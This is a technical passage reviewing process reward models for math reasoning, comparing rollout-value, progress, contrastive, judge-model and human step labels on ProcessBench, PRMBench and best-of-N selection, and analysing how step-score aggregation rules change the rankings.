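The average F1 scores favour correctness labels, but the two PRMs trained on rollout labels fail in opposite ways. On Omni-MATH, the PRM trained on Math-Shepherd passes almost everything, including 95.0% of the correct solutions, and locates only 4.0% of the errors. Its F1 of 7.7 is below what random guessing would achieve. On OlympiadBench, the PRM trained on Qwen's own rollouts rejects most of the correct solutions, passing only 41.3%, yet it locates only 12.7% of the errors. The F1 calculation above uses this model's accuracies.

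We would expect the second failure from a rollout value, which is low on problems that are too hard for the completer, even when the step is sound. The table supports this explanation. The PRM trained on judge-model labels for the same solutions passes 97.1% of the correct solutions on OlympiadBench, so the false alarms must come from the rollout labels. With rollout labels, the false-alarm rate also rises with difficulty, from 8.8% on GSM8K to 28.1% on MATH and 58.7% on OlympiadBench, though it falls to 45.6% on Omni-MATH.

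The reason the Math-Shepherd model is so lenient is less clear. Zheng and colleagues suggest that rollout labels depend heavily on the model that wrote the solutions, so a PRM trained on them may not recognise other models' mistakes. The base model evidently matters too. The PRM that Wang and colleagues released with their dataset uses labels from the same method but has a different base model, and it is much less lenient. On Omni-MATH, it locates 14.2% of the errors and passes 73.0% of the correct solutions.

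The order changes on GSM8K, where the PRM trained on Qwen's rollouts has an F1 of 74.0, against 68.2 for human labels and 60.9 for judge labels. A strong completer solves nearly all of these problems, so a failed rollout is good evidence of a mistake, and rollout value and correctness almost coincide. The lead over human labels is uncertain, though. It comes mostly from locating 62.3% rather than 53.1% of the errors in only 207 solutions, a difference of about 1.9 standard errors if we treat the two results as independent.

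How much of the gap in average F1 comes from the target? The cleanest pair is the judge labels and Qwen's rollout labels, which share the base model and the solutions. There, switching from rollout value to correctness is worth 6.4 points. The further 10 points for human labels are harder to interpret. PRM800K has different solutions, mostly convincing but wrong ones, so it contains many more errors that are difficult to spot. Its problems also come only from MATH, which makes its lead on OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH more impressive. (The 264,000 samples exceed the number of solutions in PRM800K, so the sample counts in the table may not all use the same unit.)

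The judge's weakness may also explain part of the gap. When prompted directly, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct locates 38.7% of the errors on OlympiadBench by majority vote over eight attempts. The PRM trained on its labels locates 24.7%. The judge can write out an analysis before its verdict, whereas the PRM is a tenth of the size and has to score each step directly.

Gadetsky and colleagues show that a judge's labels can improve without human labels. Their judge labels each step using the probability that a language model assigns to a "correct" or "incorrect" mark after it. Judging several solutions together makes these probabilities more reliable, because the earlier solutions and their marks serve as examples for the later ones. They train a PRM to choose error positions that score well under this joint judgement, using the solutions from PRM800K but none of the labels or reference answers. They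 report accuracy up to 15 percentage points higher than when the same judge sees one solution at a time, with the largest gains on OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. So the correctness target doesn't require human labels, and the 46.5 in Qwen's comparison is not an upper limit for labels from judge models.

### Adding progress to the label

None of these four sets of labels tests the progress target. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* comes closer. It labels 80,000 solutions from Math-Shepherd in several ways and trains Qwen3-4B-Base on each version. The rollout-value labels come from 8 rollouts per prefix with Qwen3-8B-Base. The progress baseline is the combined reward of Setlur and colleagues, $Q+\alpha A$, where $Q$ comes from the same rollouts and the progress $A$ comes from 4 rollouts per prefix with a smaller prover. This baseline therefore tests adding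 progress to rollout value and provides little evidence about progress alone.

The researchers' own label, contrastive pointwise mutual information, avoids rollouts. They ask how much a step changes a language model's belief in the right answer compared with its belief in some wrong ones. With $a$ for the right answer, $\tilde a_1,\ldots,\tilde a_M$ for wrong answers, $q$ for the problem and $s$ for the step, the label is

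$$\log\frac{p(a\mid q,s)}{p(a\mid q)}-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log\frac{p(\tilde a_m\mid q,s)}{p(\tilde a_m\mid q)}.$$

Suppose a step raises the probability of the right answer from 0.10 to 0.30 and lowers that of a single wrong answer from 0.20 to 0.10. The first term is $\log 3\approx 1.10$, the second is $\log 0.5\approx -0.69$, and the label is their difference, 1.79. The researchers use four wrong answers, mostly sampled from the model, and average over four wordings of the prompt. They then rescale the result to between 0 and 1. Like progress, this label measures a change across the step, but in the model's chance of stating the answer immediately rather than its chance of working the answer out.

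The first step's contrastive labels were noisy, so the researchers also tried a merged version that used a rollout label for the first step and contrastive labels for the rest.

| Label | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average F1 | PRMBench | MATH500, best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout value | 35.2 | 38.8 | 17.9 | 18.9 | 27.7 | 38.8 | 45.4 |
| Rollout value plus progress | 51.8 | 43.8 | 27.6 | 23.1 | 36.6 | 49.6 | 47.2 |
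| Contrastive | 49.4 | 39.6 | 24.5 | 24.8 | 34.6 | 58.8 | 48.2 |
| Merged | 52.0 | 40.8 | 28.7 | 25.6 | 36.8 | 60.7 | 49.4 |

*Results of PRMs trained on the same 80,000 solutions with four kinds of label. The first five columns of figures are ProcessBench F1 scores.*

Adding progress raises the average F1 by about 9 points. On OlympiadBench the PRM passes 64.3% of the correct solutions instead of 54.3%, as expected if subtracting the previous value removes some of the effect of difficulty. But this can't be the whole explanation, because on MATH the PRM passes fewer correct solutions, 68.5% instead of 76.8%, and F1 rises most on GSM8K, where difficulty should matter least.

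Part of the gain may not come from progress, because the combined label also uses a second completer and more than twice as many generated tokens as the plain rollout label. A fair control would average the two models' success rates without subtracting anything, but the comparison doesn't include one. The progress labels are also very noisy, with a standard error of about 0.35 when each side of a step has 4 rollouts and a success rate near 0.5.

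The training loss makes about as much difference as the label. The main comparison trains every PRM with cross-entropy loss. Switching to a loss that rewards putting the steps in the right order raised the F1 for plain rollout labels from 27.7 to 37.9, higher than any label achieved in the main comparison, including the one with progress. The contrastive label gained only one point from the same change, to 35.6. Rollout labels seem to have already carried much of the information needed to find errors, and cross-entropy seems to have made poor use of it on this dataset.

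The area under the ROC curve, which needs no cutoff, supports the same conclusion. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct step scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5. On ProcessBench's MATH subset it is 0.759 for rollout labels and 0.757 with progress added, although their F1 scores there differ by 5 points. The two PRMs rank the pooled steps about equally well, but their F1 scores can differ because the verdict on each solution depends on which step crosses the cutoff first. The area under the curve is also calculated with every step after the first error counted as incorrect, so low scores on those steps raise it even though they don't help locate the error.

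The contrastive label depends heavily on its wrong answers. Without them, it measures only how much a step raises the log-probability of the right answer, which is similar to progress. A PRM trained on this version had an F1 of 15.5 and an area under the curve of 0.419, so it ranked incorrect steps above correct ones more often than not. The researchers' explanation is that a step can make the right answer more likely without being sound.

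All these F1 scores use the best cutoff for each dataset, so they are upper bounds, like the retuned Skywork results. The full contrastive label also has different scores in different tables, with 39.5 in the ablation and 34.6 in the main comparison. That difference is larger than the gap between the contrastive label and the label with progress, so these scores are not a good basis for ranking the two on ProcessBench. The 9-point difference between plain rollout labels and the version with progress is harder to dismiss, but it comes from one training run of each on a small dataset.

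Best-of-8 puts rollout labels and progress in the same order, with smaller differences. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the PRM picks the solution with the highest average step score. Its picks are right on 45.4% of problems with rollout labels and 47.2% with progress added, a difference of nine problems, which is well within the noise. The contrastive label beats rollout labels by 2.8 points on MATH500, 2.9 on the science and mathematics questions of the MMLU exam, and 1.6 on Omni-MATH.

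### PRMBench

ProcessBench contains only naturally occurring errors and asks only for the first one. *PRMBench* (2025) instead tests whether a PRM recognises particular kinds of flaw. As the survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) describes, a language model altered solutions to introduce the flaws, human annotators checked the results, and each step has a label for its type of error. There are nine categories in three groups:

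- Simplicity covers redundant steps and circular reasoning.
- Soundness covers steps that are false, contradict other steps, break the rules of their field or express unjustified confidence.
- Sensitivity covers missing conditions, misleading statements and the ability to accept several valid solutions to one problem.

PRMBench therefore counts more kinds of steps as bad than ProcessBench does. A redundant step may be true, in which case it would be neutral in PRM800K, and ProcessBench's annotators would have no reason to mark it as an error. Since a redundant step makes no progress, progress labels might help most in the simplicity group.

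The contrastive study doesn't support this. Adding progress to rollout value raises the simplicity score by 6.3 points, compared with 12.6 for soundness and 12.1 for sensitivity. This may be because the combined label still includes the rollout value. If a redundant step comes at a point where the completer usually succeeds, its progress is zero but its label stays high, and the PRM learns to accept it. A label based on progress alone might do better, but the study didn't train a PRM on one.

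The contrastive label does much better on PRMBench than on ProcessBench. Its overall PRMBench score is 58.8, compared with 49.6 for the label with progress. For rollout labels, replacing the 8-billion-parameter completer with a 1.5-billion-parameter one barely changed the ProcessBench F1, from 27.7 to 28.4, but lowered the PRMBench score from 38.8 to 16.2. A PRM's result on one of these benchmarks is a poor predictor of its result on the other, even though both are meant to measure how well it detects errors in steps.

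### Reading errors from drops in value

Progress can be used to judge steps without being the training target. If a PRM estimates value, a sudden drop in its score is a natural sign of an error, so no progress labels are needed. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, takes this approach with a reward model trained only on whole solutions.

An ordinary reward model of this kind learns from pairs of responses, and its training pushes the final score of the better response above that of the worse one. Nothing in this training constrains the scores in between. When Nikulkov compared such models' scores halfway through two responses, most of them picked the better response about half the time, which is no better than a coin toss. He adds two penalties to the loss. With $r_k$ for the score after word piece $k$ and $r_K$ for the final score, they are

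$$\sum_{k<K}(r_k-r_K)^2\quad\text{and}\quad\sum_{k=1}^{K}(r_{k-1}-r_k)^2.$$

The first penalty pulls every intermediate score towards the final one, and the second pulls each score towards the next. In both, training adjusts only the earlier score and treats the later one as fixed. Since the model's input at each step excludes the rest of the response, its best prediction is the average final score of responses that begin the same way. The intermediate scores are therefore similar to rollout values, but they are based on continuations in the training data instead of rollouts. The match is approximate, as Nikulkov's tests show that the intermediate scores don't use all the information in the prefix.

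To find errors, the evaluation compares the score at the end of each step with the score at the end of the previous one. The comparison uses one of three rules: the difference between the raw scores, the difference after converting each score to a number between 0 and 1, or the ratio of the converted scores. The rule and its cutoff were chosen by F1 on GSM8K, separately for each model.

The choice between a difference and a ratio affects hard problems most. Suppose an error in an easy problem cuts the value from 0.9 to 0.3, and an error in a hard one cuts it from 0.10 to 0.02. The differences are −0.6 and −0.08, so a cutoff of −0.3 catches only the first error. The ratios are 0.33 and 0.20, and a cutoff of 0.5 catches both. But a ratio magnifies small fluctuations when the values are close to zero.

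Nikulkov's model, which starts from Llama 3.1 8B, has an average F1 of 44.9. The best competing method that also uses only outcome labels is ImplicitPRM, which derives its scores from how much training has changed the probability of each word piece. It gets 43.2 with the same base model and mathematical training data. The 1.7-point lead is small and inconsistent, since one variant of ImplicitPRM scores 36.7 on Omni-MATH, compared with 28.3 for Nikulkov's model. The training data matters far more, since the same method gets only 23.7 when trained on general preference data, most of it presumably not mathematics.

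On OlympiadBench, Nikulkov's model has an F1 of 34.8, compared with 19.4 for the PRM that Zhang and colleagues trained on Qwen's rollouts. Both models are essentially value estimators, but the usual rule for the Qwen model uses the level of its score, while all three of Nikulkov's rules use changes between steps. The result gives some support to the idea that changes in value locate errors better than the value itself, but it doesn't prove it, because the models also have different base models, training data and losses. Nikulkov's results don't show how the same model would do with a cutoff on the level, which could be tested without new training.

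No cutoff on a progress score can fix the cases where progress and correctness disagree. A valid step that leads to a dead end is still marked as an error, and a false step that is easy to repair is missed.

### The highest scores

The PRMs in these comparisons score far below the best results on ProcessBench. Zhang and colleagues reached an average F1 of 73.5 with a 7-billion-parameter PRM and 78.3 with a 72-billion-parameter one, both after consensus filtering of the training data. These models date from January 2025 but are still commonly used for comparison. The larger one ranks first in Nikulkov's April 2026 list of open-weight PRMs. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, from September 2026, also ranks a Qwen PRM first overall, although the paper's new method beats it by 4.2 points on the MATH subset. In the same comparison, a PRM trained on automatically generated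 pseudo-labels has a very low F1.

General language models with a suitable prompt can score higher still. In the original evaluation by Zheng and colleagues, OpenAI's o1-mini scored 87.9 overall and 82.4 on Omni-MATH with a single attempt per solution, while GPT-4o scored 61.9 overall. Reasoning models have improved greatly since 2024, so 87.9 is best treated as a lower bound on what prompted models can achieve in 2026. Mistakes in the benchmark may also account for some of the remaining gap to 100, since Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that some labelled error positions may be wrong, especially for the hardest problems.

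Prompted scores can depend heavily on how many attempts the model gets. QwQ-32B-Preview scores 71.5 with a majority vote over eight attempts, but its four subset scores average only 49.1 when it answers once, always choosing the most probable next token. The same change lowers Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct's score by less than 3 points. A PRM produces the same scores each time and doesn't have to write an analysis first, so it takes much less compute to run on thousands of solutions. For checking only a few solutions, a strong reasoning model with a prompt is the obvious baseline, and none of the PRMs trained on rollout value or progress scores close to it.

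## Measuring whether a step score picks correct answers

Until ProcessBench appeared at the end of 2024, researchers tested PRMs mainly with best-of-N. The test needs no labelled steps, so it works on any problem with a recorded answer. By this measure, rollout labels soon seemed as good as human ones.

### Human labels against outcome labels

In 2022, Uesato and colleagues found that step labels and outcome labels led to similar accuracy on grade-school math problems. A year later, Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison with a stronger model, far more human labels and the harder MATH problems, and step labels did clearly better. Their policy, fine-tuned from GPT-4, wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems, the set now called MATH500. The PRM trained on PRM800K picked a solution with the right answer on 78.2% of the problems. The ORM did slightly better than majority voting,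 and the PRM beat both for every number of solutions sampled per problem.

The three methods ranked in the same order on 234 questions from recent physics, chemistry and mathematics exams, which the models could not have seen in training. With 100 solutions per question, the PRM picked a correct answer for 72.9% of questions, the ORM for 63.8% and majority voting for 61.3%. On the calculus questions, however, the ORM scored 68.9%, below majority voting at 80.0%.

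These two reward models had very different training data, however. The ORM learned from 100 randomly sampled solutions per problem, while the PRM learned from a much smaller set made up mostly of convincing wrong solutions. To isolate the effect of the labels, Lightman and colleagues ran a smaller experiment in which the large PRM took the place of the human labellers. They trained small reward models on identical solutions with three kinds of label:

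- a label for each step up to the first error, from the large PRM
- one label per solution, also from the large PRM, which counted a solution as correct only if it accepted every step
- one label per solution from checking the final answer

With 500 solutions to choose from, step labels gave the best results at every training set size. Whole-solution labels from the large PRM were also noticeably better than labels from the answer check, presumably because the answer check rewards solutions that reach the right answer by wrong reasoning. The remaining advantage of step labels must come from marking where the error is, which an ORM has to infer from a single label for the whole solution.

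This is good evidence that correctness labels are better than outcome labels for picking answers. But the experiment did not include rollout labels.

### How rollout labels came to look as good as human ones

*MATH-SHEPHERD* provided the first evidence on rollout labels later in 2023. Wang and colleagues sampled 256 solutions per problem from several policies and scored each one by its lowest step score. They trained the ORM and the PRM on the same solutions, so comparing them shows what rollout labels on intermediate steps add to a check of the final answer.

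| Policy | Majority voting | ORM | PRM, rollout labels | Voting weighted by the PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-70B | 39.4 | 40.4 | 44.5 | 45.2 |
| LLemma-34B | 44.2 | 43.7 | 46.0 | 47.3 |
| DeepSeek-67B | 45.4 | 45.3 | 47.0 | 48.1 |

*Percentage of MATH500 problems solved with 256 solutions per problem.*

The PRM beats the ORM with all three policies, by 1.7 to 4.1 points. Its lead over majority voting is 5.1 points with LLaMA2-70B but less than 2 with the other two policies. On GSM8K, the PRM leads the ORM by only 0.7 to 1.4 points, perhaps because those problems take fewer steps, so locating the error helps less.

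Wang and colleagues also trained a PRM on PRM800K, and it did worse on MATH than the one trained on their rollout labels. They gave two reasons, neither of which concerns the quality of the labels. The solutions in PRM800K came from a GPT-4 model and look different from those of the open models they tested, which they acknowledged might have made the dataset unsuitable for those models. Their own dataset was also four times as large. They said they could not tell how much the noise in rollout labels mattered.

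The next comparison came from Luo and colleagues in 2024, whose OmegaPRM labels brought Google's Gemini Pro to 69.4% on MATH500. They used weighted voting instead of best-of-N. Each solution votes for its final answer with a weight equal to its score, so with $a_i$ for the final answer of solution $i$ and $r(S_i)$ for its score, the total for an answer $a$ is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a)\, r(S_i),$$

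and the answer with the highest total wins. If every solution has the same score, this is ordinary majority voting.

| Training labels | Gemini Pro, MATH500 | Gemma 2 27B, MATH500 | Gemini Pro, GSM8K | Gemma 2 27B, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (majority voting) | 67.2 | 54.7 | 92.7 | 90.6 |
| Rollouts, Math-Shepherd data | 67.2 | 57.4 | 92.7 | 90.5 |
| Rollouts from every step, Gemini's solutions | 67.2 | 55.2 | 91.8 | 91.4 |
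| Humans, PRM800K | 67.6 | 57.2 | 92.9 | 91.7 |
| Rollouts with binary search, OmegaPRM | 69.4 | 58.2 | 93.6 | 92.2 |

*Percentage of problems solved by voting over 64 solutions, weighted by PRMs with different training labels.*

The PRM accounts for only a small part of the 69.4% accuracy. A single attempt by Gemini Pro is right about 51% of the time, and plain voting raises that to 67.2%. The PRM adds the last 2.2 points, or 11 problems out of 500. It beats the PRM trained on human labels by nine problems with Gemini Pro and five with Gemma 2.

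Weighted voting also tends to hide differences between reward models. Suppose 40 of the 64 solutions agree on a wrong answer and 20 have the right one. To overturn the vote, a PRM has to score the right solutions more than twice as high on average as the wrong ones. In best-of-N, it only has to give one right solution the highest score. But the votes can also make up for a weak PRM's mistakes. Wang and colleagues found that weighting helped on MATH but hurt on GSM8K, where they thought the PRM was good enough to do better alone. Lightman and colleagues tried it with their PRM and saw no noticeable gain.

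OmegaPRM had an advantage with Gemini Pro because its training solutions came from the same model. This match alone was not enough to beat plain voting, since the reward model trained on every-step rollout labels also used labels from Gemini Pro and did no better than voting. Luo and colleagues' more efficient search produced far more labelled examples with the same amount of compute, which may explain OmegaPRM's better result.

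Two groups, using different models, found that PRMs trained on automatic rollout labels picked answers better than PRMs trained on the most careful human dataset available, and the automatic labels cost less. But both comparisons changed the solutions and the amount of data along with the labels, and both judged the PRMs only by final answers, which are what a rollout value predicts. The results therefore don't establish that rollout labels are as good as human ones or that their noise matters little, though it is understandable that researchers read them that way. Both papers asked for a more thorough comparison of human and automatic labels.

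### Qwen's four sets of labels under the product rule

Zhang and colleagues came closer to providing one. They took the four PRMs from the ProcessBench comparison in the previous section, which share a base model, and used each to pick from the same eight solutions per problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct generated the solutions, and the problems came from seven benchmarks ranging from GSM8K to OlympiadBench. Following Lightman and colleagues, they scored each solution by the product of its step scores.

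The PRM trained on Qwen's own rollouts had the highest mean accuracy, 65.9%, followed by the PRMs trained on judge-model labels (65.3%), human labels (64.9%) and Math-Shepherd data (64.3%). On ProcessBench, the PRM trained on human labels scored more than 16 points higher than the one trained on Qwen's rollouts.

Majority voting over the same eight solutions gets 66.2%, so none of the four PRMs was useful for picking answers under this rule. There was room for improvement, since at least one of the eight solutions was right on 74.7% of the problems.

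The differences between the targets are small and vary by benchmark. The model trained on human labels scores one point lower on average than the one trained on Qwen's rollout labels, and most of that gap comes from Minerva Math (37.1% against 41.9%). Minerva Math has only 272 problems, so the difference there is 13 problems, but it has the same weight in the mean as larger benchmarks. On OlympiadBench, the model trained on human labels scores slightly higher, with 44.0% against 43.6%. The results for the two sets of rollout labels also differ more from each other than either does from the result for human labels, so it is hard to attribute the one-point lead to the training target.

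### Why success probabilities should not be multiplied

The product rule suits correctness scores, whose product is the probability that every step is valid. Rollout values, by contrast, are all forecasts of the same event, a right final answer, and they differ only in how much of the solution the completer has to work with. If the completer itself writes the next step, the value before that step equals the average of the values it could have afterwards:

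$$Q_{t-1} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,Q_t \mid x, s_1, \ldots, s_{t-1}\,\right].$$

Multiplying these values is like multiplying successive weather forecasts. If the forecast chance of a dry evening is 30% at breakfast, 50% at noon and 90% at five o'clock, the best estimate at five is 90%, and the product of the three, 13.5%, has no meaning as a probability.

With the same numbers, choosing by the product can select the wrong solution. In an invented example, two candidate solutions to one problem have three steps each. Candidate A takes an unusual route, so the completer rarely finishes correctly from its first step, but a later step resolves the difficulty and the answer is right. Candidate B starts in the standard way but makes a mistake at the end, so its answer is wrong.

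| Candidate | Step scores | Product | Minimum | Average | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, right answer | 0.3, 0.5, 0.9 | 0.135 | 0.3 | 0.57 | 0.9 |
| B, wrong answer | 0.9, 0.9, 0.6 | 0.486 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.6 |

*Two invented solutions with rollout-value scores, under four aggregation rules.*

Only the last-step rule picks A. The other three penalise A for its low early scores, even though the solution later recovered. The true value after the last step would be 1 for A and 0 for B. The scores of 0.9 and 0.6 reflect the PRM's uncertainty about whether each answer is right, and they already take the whole solution into account. If these final scores are accurate, the earlier ones add no information about whether the answer is right. Zhang and colleagues make the same argument and conclude that the last step's score is the natural choice for PRMs trained on rollouts.

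The last-step rule seems wrong for correctness scores. A last step can follow validly from a false intermediate result, and a PRM that scores only that step should then give it a high score. Human labels in PRM800K also stop at the first error, so a PRM trained on them sees no examples of how to score a last step that comes after an error.

The minimum is a reasonable alternative to the product for correctness scores because it doesn't penalise length. Suppose a PRM scores every step of a sound 25-step solution at 0.98. In a five-step solution, it scores one doubtful step at 0.7 and the other four at 0.98. The product is 0.60 for the long solution and 0.65 for the short one, so the product ranks the short solution higher despite its doubtful step. The minimum ranks the long solution higher, with 0.98 against 0.7.

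For progress scores, the natural rule is to add them up. The sum over a solution is $Q_T - Q_0$, and all candidates for a problem start from the same $Q_0$, so the sum ranks them in the same order as the last-step rule for values. If the starting value in the example is 0.5, A's progress is −0.2, +0.2 and +0.4, which adds up to 0.4, and B's adds up to 0.1. Exact progress scores therefore have no advantage over exact value scores for picking answers. A PRM trained directly on progress labels might do worse, because its errors on individual steps would also add up.

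This casts some doubt on the contrastive study described in the previous section, the only best-of-8 comparison so far that includes progress. The study picked solutions by their average step score, and plain rollout labels did slightly worse than rollout labels with progress added. In the example, averaging rollout values picks the wrong candidate, so this selection rule may have lowered the result for plain rollout labels.

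### The ranking under three rules

Zhang and colleagues tested their argument by scoring the same PRMs under three rules. They also included two more PRMs trained on a larger set of three million rollout-labelled examples.

| Training labels | Minimum | Product | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, Qwen's solutions, hard labels, 860,000 | 64.1 | 65.9 | 66.7 |
| Rollouts, Qwen's solutions, hard labels, 3 million | 64.0 | 65.5 | 66.9 |
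| Rollouts, Qwen's solutions, soft labels, 3 million | 63.7 | 64.4 | 65.5 |
| Rollouts, Math-Shepherd, 440,000 | 64.9 | 64.3 | 65.4 |
| Judge model, Qwen's solutions, 860,000 | 65.6 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
| Humans, PRM800K, 264,000 | 65.6 | 64.9 | 64.7 |

*Mean best-of-8 accuracy over seven benchmarks. Majority voting gets 66.2.*

The choice of rule reverses the ranking, even though the PRMs, solutions and step scores stay the same. Under the minimum rule, human labels beat the 860,000 rollout-labelled examples 65.6 to 64.1, but under the last-step rule, the rollout labels win 66.7 to 64.7. If a paper reported only one of these rules, its conclusion about which target is better for picking answers would depend on which rule it reported.

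The fairest comparison probably gives each target the rule that suits it. Using the last step's score for rollout labels and the minimum step score for the others, Qwen's rollout labels lead by 1.1 points, 66.7 to 65.6. Their lead is slightly larger if the rules are fixed in advance from the theory, with the product for correctness. Rollout value is better at picking answers in both cases, as we would expect of a target that predicts the final answer. But the lead over majority voting is only half a point, and with the Math-Shepherd data the rollout labels score below voting under every rule.

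The results fit the theory less well for correctness labels. For judge labels, the product and the last step tie at 65.3, although Zhang and colleagues say that the product and the minimum both beat the last step for human and judge labels. For human labels, the product leads the last step by 0.2 points, but this lead comes entirely from the MMLU questions, and the last step does slightly better on the other six benchmarks combined. Only the minimum has a noticeable advantage over the last step for human labels, at 0.9 points. Even when a PRM is trained on correctness labels, its last score may reflect earlier errors, since its input is the whole solution.

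Multiplying probabilities can't be the whole explanation for rollout labels either, because the best of these PRMs was trained on hard labels. With hard labels from eight rollouts, candidate A's first two scores would rise from 0.3 and 0.5 to about 0.94 and 1.00, while its last score would stay at 0.9 because the last step needs no rollouts. A's product would then be 0.84 and B's would be 0.60, so the product rule would pick the right candidate. Switching from the product to the last step should therefore help PRMs trained on soft labels more than those trained on hard labels. In the three-million-example runs, the gain was slightly smaller with soft labels, at 1.1 points compared with 1.4 for hard labels.

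False alarms may explain more of the gap. On ProcessBench's harder problems, the PRM trained on Qwen's rollouts rejected many correct solutions. Under the minimum rule, a single false alarm at an early step is enough to give a correct solution a low score, whereas the last-step rule ignores it. The PRM trained on the Math-Shepherd data rejected far fewer correct solutions, so the minimum rule should hurt its results less. As expected, switching from the last step to the minimum lowers the result by 2.6 points for the PRM with Qwen's rollout labels and by 0.5 for the one with Math-Shepherd labels.

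Under the last-step rule, a rollout-trained PRM works much like an ORM, since it predicts from the complete solution whether the final answer is right. Zhang and colleagues remark that this departs from the original purpose of PRMs. The step labels may still help during training, as the early results from Wang and colleagues suggest, but anyone who only needs to pick a final answer should include an ORM in the comparison. Qwen's own 72-billion-parameter ORM reaches 68.9% on the same best-of-8 test, and the team's best PRM of the same size reaches 69.3%. The gap is small, but it doesn't measure the value of step labels because the two models also differ in their training data.

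### Where the last-step rule does not help

The advantage of the last step doesn't hold for every PRM trained on rollouts. In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues apply the three rules to PRMs that other groups released. Two come from the open-source project RLHFlow, which labelled steps the same way as Math-Shepherd but used other models to write the solutions.

| Released PRM | Source of training signal | Minimum | Product | Last step |
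|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | Rollouts | 64.5 | 64.2 | 64.1 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | Rollouts | 63.4 | 64.2 | 63.9 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | Rollouts | 63.5 | 64.9 | 63.1 |
| EurusPRM-Stage2 | Whole-solution labels | 63.0 | 62.0 | 58.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Rollouts and judge, where they agree | 67.1 | 67.6 | 66.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Rollouts and judge, where they agree | 69.2 | 69.3 | 68.5 |

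*Mean best-of-8 accuracy of released PRMs on the same seven benchmarks.*

Both RLHFlow models do best with the product. For the one with "Deepseek" in its name, the last step is the worst of the three rules, 1.8 points behind the product. The choice of rule makes little difference for the PRM that Wang and colleagues released. For the PRM that Qwen trained on the Math-Shepherd data, the last step's advantage disappears with a stronger 72-billion-parameter policy, where the last step gets 69.3% and the product 69.5%.

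The results on individual benchmarks partly explain this. On the science and mathematics questions from MMLU, the two RLHFlow models each score more than 5 points lower with the last-step rule than with the product. Without those questions, the Mistral version would score higher with the last step than with the product (63.9% against 63.3%), though the Deepseek version still wouldn't. The PRM that Qwen trained on the Math-Shepherd data also scores lower with the last step on MMLU, but higher on all six other benchmarks.

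MMLU is a multiple-choice exam, so the last step often just matches a result to one of the options. The training data for PRMs trained on free-answer problems contains few steps like that, so their last score may be unreliable. The earlier scores are redundant only if the last one is accurate. When it isn't, combining several scores can average out some of the errors, even if the combination has no meaning as a probability. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it would account for why using only the last score is right in theory and still does worse than combining scores in some cases.

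EurusPRM uses the ImplicitPRM method, so its last score depends on the words of the last step and may carry little information about earlier steps. That would explain why the last-step rule does so badly with it. The two Qwen PRMs, trained on consensus-filtered data, do best with the product of the step scores. In this they resemble PRMs trained on correctness more than those trained on plain rollout labels.

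### Aggregation when a judge picks the answer

How judgements are combined also matters when a judge model picks the answer itself, without a PRM. Zhang and colleagues tried two methods on the same eight solutions. In the pointwise method, the judge marks each step as right or wrong, and the solution with the largest share of right steps wins. In the pairwise method, the judge compares two solutions at a time in a knockout tournament, which takes seven comparisons.

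QwQ-32B-Preview scores 65.3% with the pointwise method and 67.6% with the pairwise one. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scores 65.5% and 66.6%. Ties are a likely reason for the gap. A judge that misses many errors will accept every step of several solutions, and the pointwise method then cannot rank them, whereas a direct comparison forces a choice. For QwQ, the pairwise method adds 2.3 points, more than the difference between human and rollout labels under any of the three rules.

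### Rules in published comparisons

In early results, the choice of aggregation rule made little difference. Lightman and colleagues tried the product and the minimum of the step scores, each with neutral steps counted as positive or negative, and all four versions scored between 77.4% and 78.2%. They tested only a PRM trained on human correctness labels, but Luo and colleagues cited this small difference as a reason to use the product for PRMs trained on rollouts. For that kind of PRM, Qwen's results later showed gaps of up to 1.8 points between the two rules.

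Recent comparisons still use different rules for combining step scores, sometimes within a single table. Jia and colleagues use the product for PRMs trained as yes-or-no classifiers, including their Math-Shepherd baseline, and the minimum for PRMs that give real-valued scores, including OmegaPRM. They say that the minimum follows the original papers, but Wang and colleagues used the minimum for Math-Shepherd and Luo and colleagues used the product for OmegaPRM, so each baseline is scored with the other's original rule. Neither is scored with the last-step rule, which might suit both better.

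*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* uses the last step's score for every PRM it compares. It averages the results on MATH500 over five values of N, from 8 to 128, and its new method slightly outperforms a Qwen PRM across six policies. Using the last step for every PRM may put the Qwen PRM at a disadvantage, because it is the worst rule for the released Qwen PRMs in the Qwen team's own tests. With the 7-billion-parameter version, the last step scores 1.5 points lower than the product on average, and 0.8 lower on MATH. The new method's lead could easily disappear if the Qwen PRM used the product instead. Checking this would take almost no extra computing, because all three rules use the same step scores.

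## Why the two tests rank the targets differently

In Qwen's comparison, PRMs trained on human labels scored more than 16 points higher on ProcessBench than those trained on rollout labels, but one point lower in best-of-8. One possible reason is how the two tests treat a solution that reaches the right answer through a wrong step. On ProcessBench, a PRM gets credit only for locating the error, whereas best-of-N counts the solution as a success.

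The problem of counting the whole numbers from 1 to 1000 that are not divisible by 2 or 5 shows how this can happen. In step 3, the policy wrongly counted 500 multiples of 2 or 5. If it makes another error in step 4 and writes 1000 − 500 = 400, the errors cancel and the final answer is correct. A perfectly accurate correctness score is 0 at step 3, which counts against the solution, but a perfectly accurate rollout value is 1 after step 4 because the solution reaches the right answer.

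### How often right answers contain wrong steps

ProcessBench has equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers, 200 of each for GSM8K and 500 of each for the other three subsets. The experts checked all of them for errors. Zhang and colleagues later did a similar check on one model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. They sampled eight solutions per problem, randomly chose some that had right answers, and annotated them by hand.

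| Who wrote the solutions | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve Qwen and Llama models (ProcessBench) | 3.5 | 18.8 | 32.2 | 51.8 |
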